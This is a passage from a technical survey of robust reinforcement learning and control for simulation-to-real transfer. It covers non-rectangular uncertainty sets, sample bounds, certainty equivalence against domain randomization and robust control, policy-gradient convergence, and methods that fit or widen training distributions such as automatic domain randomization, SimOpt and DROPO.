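### Why rectangularity is hard to avoid

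Without rectangularity, the problem can become much harder to solve. Wiesemann and colleagues (2013) proved that even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

Grand-Clément presents a proof that finding the worst case can be hard even when the policy has only one action. The states are cities, and the policy earns 1 whenever it is in its home city. The adversary sets the probabilities of travelling along each road, but the probabilities of arriving in each city must also add up to 1. This condition links the choices in different cities, so the set of allowed probabilities is not rectangular. The adversary tries to keep the policy away from home for as long as possible, and it can achieve the lowest conceivable return only if some tour visits every city exactly once. Finding the worst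 case would therefore determine whether such a tour exists, which is a famously hard problem.

The result doesn't make every simulator intractable. If a simulator has one or two constant parameters, a designer can test a fixed policy on a grid of their values. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also points out that a known hardness construction uses many linear constraints, whereas the uncertainty sets it studies have a single limit on the total deviation across all states.

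One way to relax rectangularity is to let the adversary choose separately at each state but not for each action, which Wiesemann and colleagues called s-rectangularity. In the earlier example of a motor with unknown wiring, the adversary must then fix the wiring before it sees the command, so a policy that chooses between the two commands at random guarantees ½ instead of 0. But s-rectangularity doesn't help in the two-step problem, because the adversary can still choose a new b in each state. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes rectangular sets as quite conservative because they rule out relations between the transition probabilities of different states.

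Factor models link the transition distributions of different states, which might represent shared physics. Each distribution is a mixture, with known weights, of a few underlying distributions called factors. The adversary chooses the factors, so each choice affects every state that uses them. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) showed that this doesn't remove the pessimism. Factor models are compatible with a Bellman equation only if the reward does not depend on the next state, and their worst-case returns are then the same as for the smallest rectangular set that contains them. More generally, the paper proved that only rectangular sets are compatible with a Bellman equation for all rewards. Designers therefore need other methods, such as a policy with memory, to benefit from a parameter staying constant.

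### How much data robust learning needs

Some recent theory asks how many simulated transitions an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal robust policy. Chi and colleagues consider S states, A actions and a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action. For a total-variation set of radius σ, a policy within δ of the best worst-case return needs on the order of

SA / ( (1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · δ² )

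samples, ignoring logarithms. The ordinary problem has (1 − γ)³ in place of the first two factors. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, robust learning therefore needs about a tenth as many samples.

The adversary makes the problem easier by making the distant future matter less. Whatever the policy does, the adversary can move probability σ to the worst state at the next step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of the best and worst states can then differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)). This bound is about 9 in this example, compared with 100 without an adversary. Robust learning isn't easier under every measure of distance between distributions, and Chi and colleagues report that it can be significantly harder than ordinary learning for some chi-square radii.

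A learner may also have access to only one training environment, in which it can't restart from any state it likes. Ghosh and colleagues describe an "information deficit", in which the adversary leads the policy to states that training seldom or never visits. Their algorithm adds a bonus for actions it has tried rarely, so that it explores them. For runs of H steps, the samples it needs are on the order of

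- H⁵(1 + σ)SA/δ² for chi-square sets, which matches the lower bound up to logarithms, and
- H⁵ · exp(2H²) · SA/(p·δ²) for KL sets, where p is the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy.

The KL lower bound lacks the exponential factor, which is already about 10⁸⁷ for H = 10. The KL result therefore shows that learning is possible in principle, but doesn't usefully estimate how long training would take.

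These bounds are difficult to apply to a robot because they depend on the number of states. Dividing each of the hopper's twelve observed numbers into ten intervals would give 10¹² states. Ghosh and colleagues tested their algorithm on a gambling problem and Frozen Lake, a small grid with slippery squares. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) used the same two problems to test a robust form of tree search, which plans by simulating possible futures from the current state. The error of this robust search falls as 1/√n with n simulations, the same rate as for ordinary tree search.

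Gu and colleagues avoid a dependence on the number of states by assuming a linear factor model with d known features. After K training runs, their algorithm's average shortfall is on the order of d²H²/√K. The algorithm also works with continuous actions, but a robot's physics may not fit the linear model, and the tests used a simulated problem designed to fit it.

Distributionally robust methods for continuous robot simulators mostly lack such guarantees. EPOpt and RAPO both use neural networks, for which none of these sample bounds holds.

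### Parameters that keep drifting

Many real parameters change during a run, but not arbitrarily at every step. *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, starting with a weakness of drawing parameters once per run. As a policy with memory identifies the parameter, it becomes more certain of its estimate and increasingly adapts to it. If the real parameter then changes, the policy responds slowly because old observations still influence the estimate.

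They propose training in a simulator where uncertainty about the parameter doesn't systematically shrink during a run. Their simplest version redraws the parameter from P with probability α at each step and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary domain randomization, and setting α = 1 redraws the parameter at every step.

In the two-step problem, suppose b is initially +1 or −1 with equal probability and the simulator redraws it before the second step with probability α. The policy that treats b as fixed has an expected cost of 1 + α. If the second step had a squared cost instead, the best policy would cancel x(1) but counteract only a fraction 1 − α of the observed b, so it would rely less on that observation when a redraw was more likely.

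At the start of a run the policy has no observations, so its uncertainty is unusually high. Mueller and colleagues therefore let it observe the system for a while before the task begins. If the parameter were constant, this warm-up would be harmful, because it could reveal the parameter and remove the uncertainty before the task started.

The paper's experiments are about finance. In one example, a policy invests in an asset whose average return suddenly turns from positive to negative. The policy trained with a constant average return earned more before the change, but it cut its investment slowly afterwards and ended up worse off overall. The paper also reports better results on real market data for hedging, which means trading to offset the risk of a financial contract.

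It is unclear how well this carries over to robots. Mueller and colleagues assume that the policy can't affect the process it observes, whereas a hopper's actions change its movement and how much it learns about its mass. Their theory also needs an extra condition to rule out the instability that drift can cause, and a simulated robot may not meet that condition. The designer has to choose α, preferably from measurements of how quickly the real parameters change.

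### Choosing the radius

If the designer has data from the real system, they can use statistics to choose the radius of the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément notes that a robust policy is at least as likely to match or exceed its worst-case return over the set as the set is to contain the true model. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, the policy has at least a 95% chance of achieving that return.

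Suppose the designer has recorded which of the three surfaces appeared in each of n real crossings, and the frequencies match P. A standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% KL radius of about 3/n. The best policy is Fast for radii below about 0.02, Careful up to about 0.88 and Cautious above that. With 100 crossings the radius is 0.03 and the designer chooses Careful, while with 1,000 it is 0.003 and the designer chooses Fast. The approximation is poor for 100 crossings because only one of them was icy. Also, a surface that never appeared would have zero probability.

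Rectangular sets make this calculation more conservative. With 1,000 state-action pairs, a simple bound requires 99.995% confidence in each set to give 95% confidence that every set contains the true distribution. The adversary can then choose the worst distribution in every set at once, even though the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the most harmful direction.

More often there are no such data, and the radius is a free choice. Dam and colleagues call it a design choice, and the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues takes it as an input. The guarantee holds only if the real machine lies within the chosen set. The designer can't find the right radius by testing on P, because a radius of zero gives the highest average return there, at least if training finds the best policy. The designer also can't copy a value from one method to another, because the meaning of 0.1 depends on the distance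 used and on whether it is measured over parameters or next states.

Researchers can instead try several radii and keep the one that does best on the altered models used for testing. The result then depends partly on advance knowledge of the test. A comparison with domain randomization is fair only if researchers tune its parameter ranges the same way.

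## How do the objectives compare when the model is estimated from data?

In the earlier examples, the range of models was given. If the designer instead estimates the model from experiments on the real machine, the range shrinks as data accumulate, and any sensible design approaches the best controller for that machine. Designs can still differ in how fast they approach it and how much data they need before they work at all. Fujinami and colleagues compared certainty equivalence, domain randomization and robust control on both counts in their 2025 paper on sample efficiency.

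### From experiments to a controller

The machine follows x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t), and the designer knows none of the d entries in the matrices A and B. Let ξ be the list of these entries. The designer runs N experiments with random inputs and picks the estimate ξ̂ that minimizes the squared error in predicting the recorded movements.

The Fisher information, FI, is a matrix that measures how much one experiment reveals about ξ. If a is the only unknown and the noise has variance 1, FI is the expected sum of x² over the experiment, because the effect of a stands out from the noise when the deviation is large. The errors in ξ̂ have a covariance of about FI⁻¹/N. The designer estimates FI from the same data and draws a confidence ellipsoid around ξ̂, which contains every ξ that satisfies

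(ξ − ξ̂)ᵀ · N·FI · (ξ − ξ̂) ≤ 16·( d + log(2/δ) ).

With enough experiments, the ellipsoid contains the true system with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The three designs use these results differently:

- Certainty equivalence treats ξ̂ as exact.
- Domain randomization minimises the average cost over a uniform distribution on the ellipsoid.
- Robust control minimises the largest regret over the ellipsoid.

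Robust control usually minimises the worst-case cost, but Fujinami and colleagues used regret because it simplifies the analysis. For domain randomization the choice makes no difference, because regret is the cost minus each model's lowest achievable cost, which doesn't depend on the controller.

### How fast the excess cost falls

The excess cost is the controller's cost on the true system minus the lowest cost achievable on that system. For certainty equivalence with a small estimation error e, the excess cost is approximately ½·eᵀHe, where H is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the cost rises as the estimate moves away from the truth. There is no first-order term because the correct estimate gives the lowest cost. Squared errors shrink as 1/N, so the excess cost does too.

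The average of ½·eᵀHe over the random errors is ½·tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N, where the trace, tr, sums the contributions from errors in every direction. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved in 2021 that tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N is the best possible rate, up to a constant factor, for any method that turns such data into a controller. The table gives the bounds from Fujinami and colleagues, without constants. Its last column, explained below, lists only the factors that differ between the designs.

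| Design | Leading term of the excess cost | Experiments needed before the bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N | p¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N | p¹¹·b¹⁶ |
| Robust control | d·‖H·FI⁻¹‖/N | the larger of p⁴ and 1/r² |

Domain randomization reaches the optimal rate only because its training distribution narrows as data arrive. Its bound contains an extra term, 2·tr(V·H), where V is the covariance of the training distribution. On the ellipsoid, V shrinks as 1/N, while a distribution of fixed width would generally leave an excess cost however much data were collected. Setting V to zero minimizes this term and gives certainty equivalence, so the bound provides no reason to randomize. Fujinami and colleagues chose the widest distribution that keeps the optimal rate, hoping the spread would help when data are scarce.

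The norm in the robust bound, ‖H·FI⁻¹‖, measures the effect of error in the direction that raises the cost most, and the factor d counts every direction as if it raised the cost that much. Their product is never smaller than the trace and can be up to d times as large. With three state variables and three inputs, d is 18. The bound still improves on earlier work by Dean and colleagues (2020), in which the excess cost of robust control fell only as 1/√N.

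### An estimate that is slightly too low

In the one-dimensional example, where the true value of a is 1.05 and the estimate is 1.01, certainty equivalence gave an unstable loop. If the data place a between 0.96 and 1.06, the other two designs give gains that stabilise the loop for every value in that range.

| Design | Gain g | Factor per step at a = 1.05 | Cost if a = 1.05 | Cost if a = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
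| Certainty equivalence | 0.042 | 1.008 | infinite | 44 |
| Domain randomization | 0.082 | 0.968 | 123 | 56 |
| Robust (worst-case regret) | 0.088 | 0.962 | 117 | 58 |
| Best for a = 1.05 | 0.106 | 0.944 | 112 | 67 |

If the estimate is exactly right, domain randomization has a 27% higher cost than certainty equivalence, and the robust design has a 33% higher cost. If a is 1.05, both are within 10% of the lowest achievable cost.

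The quadratic formula applies only to small errors. For this system H is about 62,600, so the formula predicts an excess cost of 50 for an error of 0.04. The actual excess cost is infinite because the estimate was too low, and certainty equivalence fails for every estimate below about 1.016.

If each experiment has a Fisher information of 100 and the errors are roughly normal, certainty equivalence has a 25% chance of producing an unstable loop after 4 experiments, 4% after 25 and 0.03% after 100. After 100 experiments, the formula gives an average excess cost of about 3, which is less than 3% of the lowest achievable cost. Accounting for uncertainty therefore matters a lot after 4 experiments but very little after 100.

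### When the guarantees begin

The burn-in is the number of experiments needed before a bound applies. In the table of bounds, p measures the cost of controlling the true system. With one state variable, p is the lowest achievable cost, which is 112 here. The number b is the larger of 1 and the size of the matrix B.

The radius r must be small enough that, for any set of models within r of the true system, the best controller for some model in the set stabilises all the others and limits how much the state varies. In the example, a general theorem guarantees this only for r = 2 × 10⁻¹³. Fujinami and colleagues show that r = 0.75 works, because for any set of values of a between 0.3 and 1.8, the best controller for the largest value also stabilises the systems with the other values.

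With p = 112 and r = 0.75, the robust burn-in contains a factor of about 10⁸, compared with 10²⁰ for certainty equivalence and 10²² for domain randomization. None of these is a realistic estimate of how much data is needed, since certainty equivalence almost never failed after 100 experiments in the calculation above. Fujinami and colleagues stress that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Still, the ordering could arise because certainty equivalence requires an estimate accurate enough for its own controller to stabilise the true system, while robust control requires only an ellipsoid small enough for one controller to stabilise every system in it.

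The proven burn-in for domain randomization is longer than for certainty equivalence, though the experiments suggest the opposite. Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out that, on a wide ellipsoid, the domain-randomized controller has a very high cost near the true system and a low cost elsewhere. They conjecture that domain randomization's real burn-in lies between those of the other two designs.

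### Is robust control really slower with plenty of data?

Fujinami and colleagues also conjecture that the robust bound is tight, because robust control is designed for the most harmful error in the ellipsoid while actual errors point in random directions. They have no lower bound to prove it.

The conjecture is doubtful for the regret version. On a small ellipsoid, the regret on each model is approximately a weighted squared distance between the chosen gain and the best gain for that model. The ellipsoid is symmetric about ξ̂, so these best gains are nearly symmetric about the certainty-equivalent gain, which therefore approximately minimises the maximum distance to them. With enough data, minimising the worst regret should give almost the same controller as certainty equivalence, and the same leading term.

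In the one-dimensional example, when the range narrows from 0.96–1.06 to 1.00–1.02, a fifth of its width, the difference between the regret design's gain and the certainty-equivalent gain falls from 0.046 to 0.003, about a fifteenth. The gain that minimises the worst cost is always set by the upper end of the range, and its difference from the certainty-equivalent gain falls only from 0.081 to 0.014, about a sixth. A lasting disadvantage is therefore more plausible for worst-case cost than for worst-case regret.

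### What the experiments found

Fujinami and colleagues tested the three designs on a system with three weakly coupled state variables. Two of the system's three natural modes grow without control. As in the one-dimensional example, they weighted control effort 1,000 times as heavily as deviations. They repeated the test with 500 random seeds and compared the median excess costs.

Domain randomization and robust control both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. The theory supports robust control's early advantage and domain randomization's later rate of improvement, but it does not yet explain why domain randomization did well with little data.

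Robust control may progress more slowly partly because the ellipsoid is so wide. With 18 unknown entries and δ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the formula extends the ellipsoid about 17.6 standard errors in each direction. A standard 50% ellipsoid for normally distributed errors would extend 4.2 standard errors. The larger ellipsoid includes errors that almost never occur, and robust control is designed to handle them too. A smaller ellipsoid might reduce this disadvantage.

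They also compared certainty equivalence with domain randomization on a nonlinear pendulum, using 100 seeds. The controller repeatedly planned a short way ahead, using the estimated model for certainty equivalence and the average over several sampled models for domain randomization. Domain randomization again had the lower cost with little data, and the two improved at the same rate as data increased. The pendulum test did not include robust control, so all three designs can be compared only on the three-state system.

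All the bounds assume that the true machine is linear, that the controller observes its full state, and that some value of ξ reproduces the machine exactly. If the last assumption fails, more data can shrink the ellipsoid around a wrong model, which is also a risk in EPOpt's second stage. Fujinami and colleagues point out that tolerance of such errors is a key explanation for domain randomization's success in robotics, but they leave studying it to future work.

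### Can gradient descent find the average-case controller?

The comparison assumes that the designer can find the controller with the lowest average cost. In the experiments, Fujinami and colleagues drew a fixed sample of models, started from the certainty-equivalent gain and used gradient descent on the total cost. They skipped any model that the current gain left unstable, since its cost has no finite gradient. This can still work, because models that are only just stable have steep gradients that push the gain away from instability, but the researchers had no proof that the method converges.

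For a single model, Fazel and colleagues showed in 2018 that the excess cost is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient, a property called gradient dominance, so the gradient is zero only at the best controller. This argument fails for an average over several models, because their gradients can cancel at a controller that is not the best one.

In March 2025, Fujinami and colleagues gave the first proof of convergence for the average over a fixed sample. It requires the models to be very similar and the first controller to stabilise all of them at no more than eight times the lowest average cost. The matrices A and B may differ between models by at most

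1 / ( 500,000 · b · p^5.5 ),

where p is now the trace of the cost matrix, which is still 112 in the one-dimensional example. There the limit is about 10⁻¹⁷, smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers near 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic. Yet the average cost in that example is convex even for a between 0.9 and 1.2, so gradient descent with small enough steps works over a far wider range than the theorem covers.

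Finding a suitable first controller is a separate problem, which discount annealing solves by multiplying the penalty at step t by γᵗ. This has the same effect as multiplying A and B by √γ, which makes every model easier to stabilise. For a between 0.96 and 1.06, even a gain of zero stabilises all the scaled models if γ is below 0.89. The algorithm optimises the gain for that γ, raises γ a little, and repeats until γ reaches 1.

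In March 2026, *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* proved that gradient descent with new models at every update also comes within any chosen tolerance of the lowest average cost, with high probability. The proof again requires a good first controller and very similar models. The authors call the similarity condition "very restrictive", and in the one-dimensional example the models must be within about 10⁻¹⁷ of each other. Each update must also use enough models to keep the gradient accurate, and that number grows roughly with the inverse square of the tolerance.

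They then tested the method well outside that condition, on a linearised cart-pole with a pole length between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. Across 1,000 trials, drawing eight new models for each update produced controllers with a lower average cost and less variation between trials than using a fixed sample of eight, but training took 40.5 seconds instead of 33.1. The result supports fresh sampling in practice, but it does not test the theorem's settings because the researchers chose the step size and batch size by trial and error.

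In September 2026, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie replaced gradient steps with policy iteration. Their algorithm evaluates the current gain on each sampled model, holds those results fixed while it solves for a better shared gain, and moves only part of the way towards it. They prove that, under a smoothness assumption, a small enough step keeps every sampled model stable and lowers the average cost. The gradient then approaches zero, but they need to assume gradient dominance to guarantee that the method reaches the global minimum. On 50 pendulums whose mass and length varied by up to 25%, the method took a nearly straight path to the best gain from one starting point and a less direct path from another.

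### When one gain is not enough

The convergence results above all require a single gain that stabilises every model. Fujinami and colleagues extended the theory to policies with memory in September 2026, starting from a system in which a is either 1.1 or −1.1. No single gain stabilises both cases, but a policy that uses the previous state does:

u(t) = −0.21·x(t−1).

In the long run, deviations then shrink to about 0.85 times their previous size at each step, whether a is 1.1 or −1.1. When a = −1.1, they also alternate in sign.

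They prove that policy gradient converges for linear policies that use a fixed number of recent states, under conditions like those of the March 2025 paper. The example shows that memory helps a policy handle more variation between models, but the proof allows less variation as the memory grows, so the theorem does not cover the main advantage of these policies.

The designer also has to choose the length of the memory, and no general procedure can determine in advance how much three or more models need. The algorithm starts with only the current state, applies discount annealing, and adds one past state whenever γ stops rising. On ten linearised pendulums with masses and lengths drawn between 0.5 and 5, it succeeded once the policy used five states.

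A more flexible policy did not always do better. With a = 2 or −2, a policy that used the last five states reduced the cost to 5.1, while a general linear controller with its own internal state reduced it only to 21.8. The general controller can represent every policy of the simpler kind if it has enough internal state, so Fujinami and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the simpler policy being easier to optimise.

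For some uncertain systems, no single linear policy, however long its memory, stabilizes every possible model. One example is the system x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), where b is either 1.1 or −1.1, so the designer doesn't know which way the input pushes. If the closed loop is stable, its characteristic polynomial, with leading coefficient 1, must be positive at 1. For any fixed linear policy, the value at 1 is proportional to b, so it cannot be positive in both cases. A nonlinear policy could get around this by applying a small test input and choosing its direction from the response, but the convergence proofs do not cover such policies.

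## How does the training distribution set the robustness a policy gets?

Without data from the real machine, a designer usually has to guess the range of simulated models, and the guess can matter more than the choice of objective. In the one-dimensional linear example with a heavy penalty on control effort, a designer who expects a to lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and minimises the worst cost over that range gets a gain of 0.195. A designer who expects a to lie between 0.9 and 1.2 and minimises only the average cost gets a gain of 0.252.

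If the real a is 1.2, the first controller multiplies the deviation by 1.005 at each step, which makes the loop unstable, while the second multiplies it by 0.948, which keeps it stable. The first designer chose the more cautious objective but got the less robust controller, because the range of a in that design did not include 1.2.

The table gives the best gain for each objective under three training distributions. The triangular distribution peaks at 1.05 and falls to zero at both limits.

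| Distribution of a | Average case | CVaR, ε = 0.2 | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.126 | 0.165 | 0.195 |
| Triangular, 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.219 | 0.275 | 0.369 |
| Uniform, 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.252 | 0.324 | 0.369 |

A controller needs a gain above 0.2 to stabilise a system with a = 1.2, and none of the objectives produces a gain that high when the training range stops at a = 1.1. Raising that upper limit to 1.2 doubles the average-case gain for uniform draws, while keeping the narrower range and switching from the average to the worst case raises it by only 55%.

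### Choices hidden in a range

A range sets only a parameter's limits, so training also needs a probability distribution over the values between them. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz et al., 2019) describes uniform draws as the most common choice. In the example, high values of a are rarer under a triangular distribution, so the average-case gain falls and the cost at a = 1.2 roughly doubles. The CVaR gain also falls, because the worst fifth of models now starts at a = 1.105 instead of 1.14. The minimax gain doesn't change, because the limits are the same.

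The scale on which a parameter is sampled also matters. Peng and colleagues varied the friction of their puck between 0.1 and 5. If the draws are uniform in friction, 8% of them fall below 0.5, compared with 41% if they are uniform in the logarithm of friction. An average-case policy would train on these slippery pucks five times as often in the second case. If slippery pucks are the hardest, the worst tenth of models covers friction below 0.59 in the first case and below 0.15 in the second. The worst-case objective is the same in both cases because the range is the same.

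With several parameters, the designer must also decide how they vary together. If ten parameters are independent, all ten fall in their least favourable tenth only once in 10¹⁰ draws on average. That combination will almost never appear in average-case training, and it makes up at most a billionth of the tail for CVaR with ε = 0.1. A minimax designer who guards against every combination of values in the ten ranges has to allow for it fully. Replacing this box of combinations with the largest ellipsoid inside it would exclude the corners. If the ranges are scaled to equal width, the corners lie √10 (about 3.2) times as far from the centre as the middle of a face does.

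Sampling parameters independently can also make a real danger look negligible. If ten motor strengths are sampled independently, all ten are in their lowest tenth in one run out of ten billion. But a low battery weakens every motor at once, and if the strengths depend only on the battery, this happens in one run out of ten. Lee advises designers to include such dependencies, and warns that implausible or inconsistent combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong behavior.

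### Does a wider range transfer better?

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 simulated control tasks with three learning algorithms: PPO, which learns from fresh runs of the current policy; SAC, which also reuses old data; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model and plans with it. Each algorithm trained at five levels of randomization, from none to "Extensive". The four randomized levels varied mass, joint damping, actuator strength, friction and link length.

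They then tested the policies, without further training, on two fixed sets of 15 models, one close to the nominal machine and the other with shifted values, such as a mass 15% to 30% above or below nominal. The Broad and Extensive training ranges included both sets.

Randomization often helped, but widening the range did not reliably improve transfer, even when the range included the test conditions. On the near-nominal models, Narrow randomization often did better than no randomization, and widening the range further could reduce the gain. On a task where a finger spins an object, Narrow randomization also did well on the shifted models, which lay outside its range. None of the three algorithms benefited consistently more than the others.

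One possible reason is that near-nominal draws become rare as the ranges widen, because all five parameters must be near their nominal values at once. The table shows how often each level would produce a model from each test region, assuming that the parameters are drawn independently and that all five are shifted in the shifted region.

| Training level | Range of mass | Near-nominal draws | Shifted draws |
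|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85 to 1.15 × nominal | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.80 to 1.20 × nominal | 15% | 0.2% |
| Broad | 0.70 to 1.30 × nominal | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.50 to 1.80 × nominal | 0.16% | 0.19% |

Extensive training includes every test model, but only about one draw in 600 is near-nominal. The other draws still help, because a neural network can apply what it learns on one model to similar ones. Hamed and colleagues suggest that wide ranges make learning harder and leave less experience for any one region.

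The wider ranges also have different centres. Average damping is 1.1 times nominal at the Narrow level and 1.65 times at the Extensive level, so a policy trained at the Extensive level faces heavier damping on average as well as more variation.

Hamed and colleagues trained several policies in each setting but tested only the one that performed best in training. The spread in their results therefore shows how one policy's performance varied across models, not how much results would vary between training runs, so a small difference between two levels could be luck. If wide ranges make training less reliable, testing only the best run would also hide some of that effect.

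### Widening the range as the policy improves

Automatic domain randomization, the method from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, starts with a single model based on measurements of the real robot. It then adjusts the upper and lower limits of each parameter during training:

- pick one parameter at random and fix it at one of its two limits,
- draw all the other parameters from their current ranges,
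- run the policy and record its number of successes, and
- once there are enough results for that limit, move it outwards if the average is above a high threshold, or inwards if it is below a low one.

The researchers measured the overall width of the ranges by their entropy, which for uniform, independent parameters is the average logarithm of the widths. They compared several policies on the block-turning task, running each for 500 trials in simulation and ten on the real hand. The simulated trials used the manual ranges, and the maximum was 50 successes per trial.

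| Training | Entropy | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand | Median successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

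The XXL policy's typical range was about 3.6 times as wide as the small policy's, and its mean on the real hand was 32, compared with 1.4. But the small, medium and large policies are snapshots from different stages of training, so those with wider ranges had also trained for longer. The XL and XXL policies also used more computing power.

The fairest comparison is between the manual and large policies, which trained for the same time (nearly 14 days) with the same settings apart from the ranges. They did about equally well in simulation, but the large policy had five times as many successes on the real hand. The manual ranges were out of date by then because the researchers had not adjusted them for hardware changes. On the original robot, manually tuned ranges had given a mean of 18.8, higher than the XL policy's 16.0. The experiment shows that the automatic method can save much retuning,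 but not that its ranges are better than carefully tuned ones. OpenAI also notes in its summary that automatic randomization does worse than the manual baseline at first.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hamed and colleagues, but the automatic method widens a range only after the policy can handle the range's current limits. The hand's policy also had memory, and the researchers hypothesize that a sufficiently varied distribution forces such a policy to learn to adapt, because its network is too small to store a separate solution for every model. Transfer would then depend less on whether the training range includes the real hand.

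The final range depends on what the policy can do rather than on the real machine, so it can extend far beyond realistic values for an easy parameter and stop short of the real value for a difficult one. The method also tests each limit separately, with the other parameters drawn at random, so it rarely tests several limits at once.

*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) introduced DORAEMON, a method that explicitly aims to increase the entropy of the training distribution. Entropy alone would favour ever wider ranges, so any such method also needs a limit, such as a minimum level of performance. The result still depends on a hidden choice of scale. Between fixed limits, the distribution with the highest entropy is uniform in friction if the designer measures entropy over friction itself, and uniform in the logarithm of friction if the designer measures it over the logarithm.

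### Searching for difficult models

Mehta and colleagues keep the parameter limits fixed and learn where to sample within them. Their method, active domain randomization, shares the abbreviation ADR with automatic domain randomization. It trains a classifier to tell runs on randomized models from runs on a reference model. A group of samplers earns a reward for proposing parameters that make the two kinds of run easy to tell apart, and a repulsion term keeps the samplers from all proposing the same parameters. The policy trains on the proposed models. As it learns to behave similarly on them and on the reference model, the reward shrinks and the samplers move to other parameters.

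The first test of active domain randomization used a simulated lunar lander with an engine strength between 8 and 20. The default was 13, and weaker engines made landing harder. Training uniformly on the hardest settings, 8 to 11, gave better results across the whole range than training uniformly from 8 to 20. Active domain randomization did nearly as well as training on this hand-picked range, without being given the hard settings in advance. It sampled almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then sampled strong engines more often, and moved to weak ones once the policy had learned to land with the strong ones. On a puck-pushing task, it did better than uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions, some of which lay outside the training range.

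Sampling hard models more often without correcting for it changes the objective, even if the stated range and the training algorithm stay the same. This happened with the oversampled ice in the earlier example. In the linear example, suppose the stated range is 0.9 to 1.2 but the sampler ends up drawing only values between 1.1 and 1.2. The best gain is then 0.302, the same as for CVaR with ε = 1/3. Compared with the average-case design, this gain lowers the worst cost from 635 to 476 and raises the average cost over the full range from 224 to 237.

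A designer may well prefer that controller, but its lower worst-case cost is not evidence that the sampler solves the average-case problem better. The controller should be compared with a CVaR policy. Importance weights or fingerprint policy optimisation would preserve the original objective, while RoML changes it explicitly through the designer's choice of ε. Active domain randomization has no such setting, so its objective depends on which models the samplers end up selecting. It also rewards the samplers for finding models that differ from the reference model. Difference is only a proxy for difficulty, since an unusually easy model can differ from the reference as much as a hard one.

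If a curriculum starts with easy models and ends with draws from P, the final objective is still the average over P, although the early stages can influence which policy training finds. Lee recommends keeping some easier cases in the mix, because a policy can otherwise forget simpler behaviour, and checking that the final distribution covers the intended conditions.

### Fitting the distribution to the real machine

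EPOpt's optional second stage used data from the target machine to correct P. Several later methods follow the same idea but differ in what they measure.

SimOpt, from *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), compares movements. Each round trains a policy on the current distribution P, runs it on the real robot and runs it again in simulation under many values of ξ. Let D(ξ) be the difference between the simulated and real movements. SimOpt then chooses a new distribution P′:

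minimise over P′: E[ D(ξ) ], with ξ drawn from P′ and KL(P′, P) at most δ.

The limit δ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps P from changing too much in one round. This matters because the current policy has trained only on models from P and may behave badly on very different ones.

BayRn, from *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020), chooses the training distribution P using only the return on the real robot, not the robot's movements. It trains a policy in simulation with a given choice of limits or other settings for P, then measures the policy's return on the real robot. It uses a statistical model to predict the return for untried settings and choose which to test next. BayRn can therefore choose a distribution that leaves out the real parameter values if the resulting policy works better. On two real robot tasks, it gave a higher median return and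 less variation than the baseline methods. Its disadvantage is that every data point requires training a new policy.

DROPO uses recordings made in advance, so no partly trained policy has to run on the robot. It fits the mean and variance of each parameter to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. Before predicting each movement, it resets the simulator to the recorded state, so small errors do not accumulate. This requires measurements of the robot's full state.

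*Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2022) compared these three methods with DROID, which replays recorded actions in simulation without resetting the simulator. The benchmark used four simulated robots, and another version of the simulator stood in for the real machine. The robots had from 4 uncertain parameters, for the hopper, to 30, for the humanoid. SimOpt collected at most five short runs, about ten seconds of movement in total, and the two offline methods used the same recordings.

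- DROPO solved all four tasks from a single run, even with noisy measurements, but needed more tuning and computation than the others.
- SimOpt solved all four within five runs when measurements were exact. With noise, its partly trained policies sometimes failed on the target and held back later rounds.
- DROID was unstable on the walker, where the repeated actions could make the simulated robot fall and the comparison then provided little information.
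- BayRn did poorly with eight or more parameters, although it also started with the target returns of ten other policies.

In another test, Tiboni and colleagues set some parameters 20% too low and did not let the methods correct them. DROPO did best overall, and SimOpt failed on the humanoid. BayRn did best on the hopper, probably because it optimised the return directly instead of trying to find the right parameters. All results were averages over only three random seeds, and none came from a real robot.

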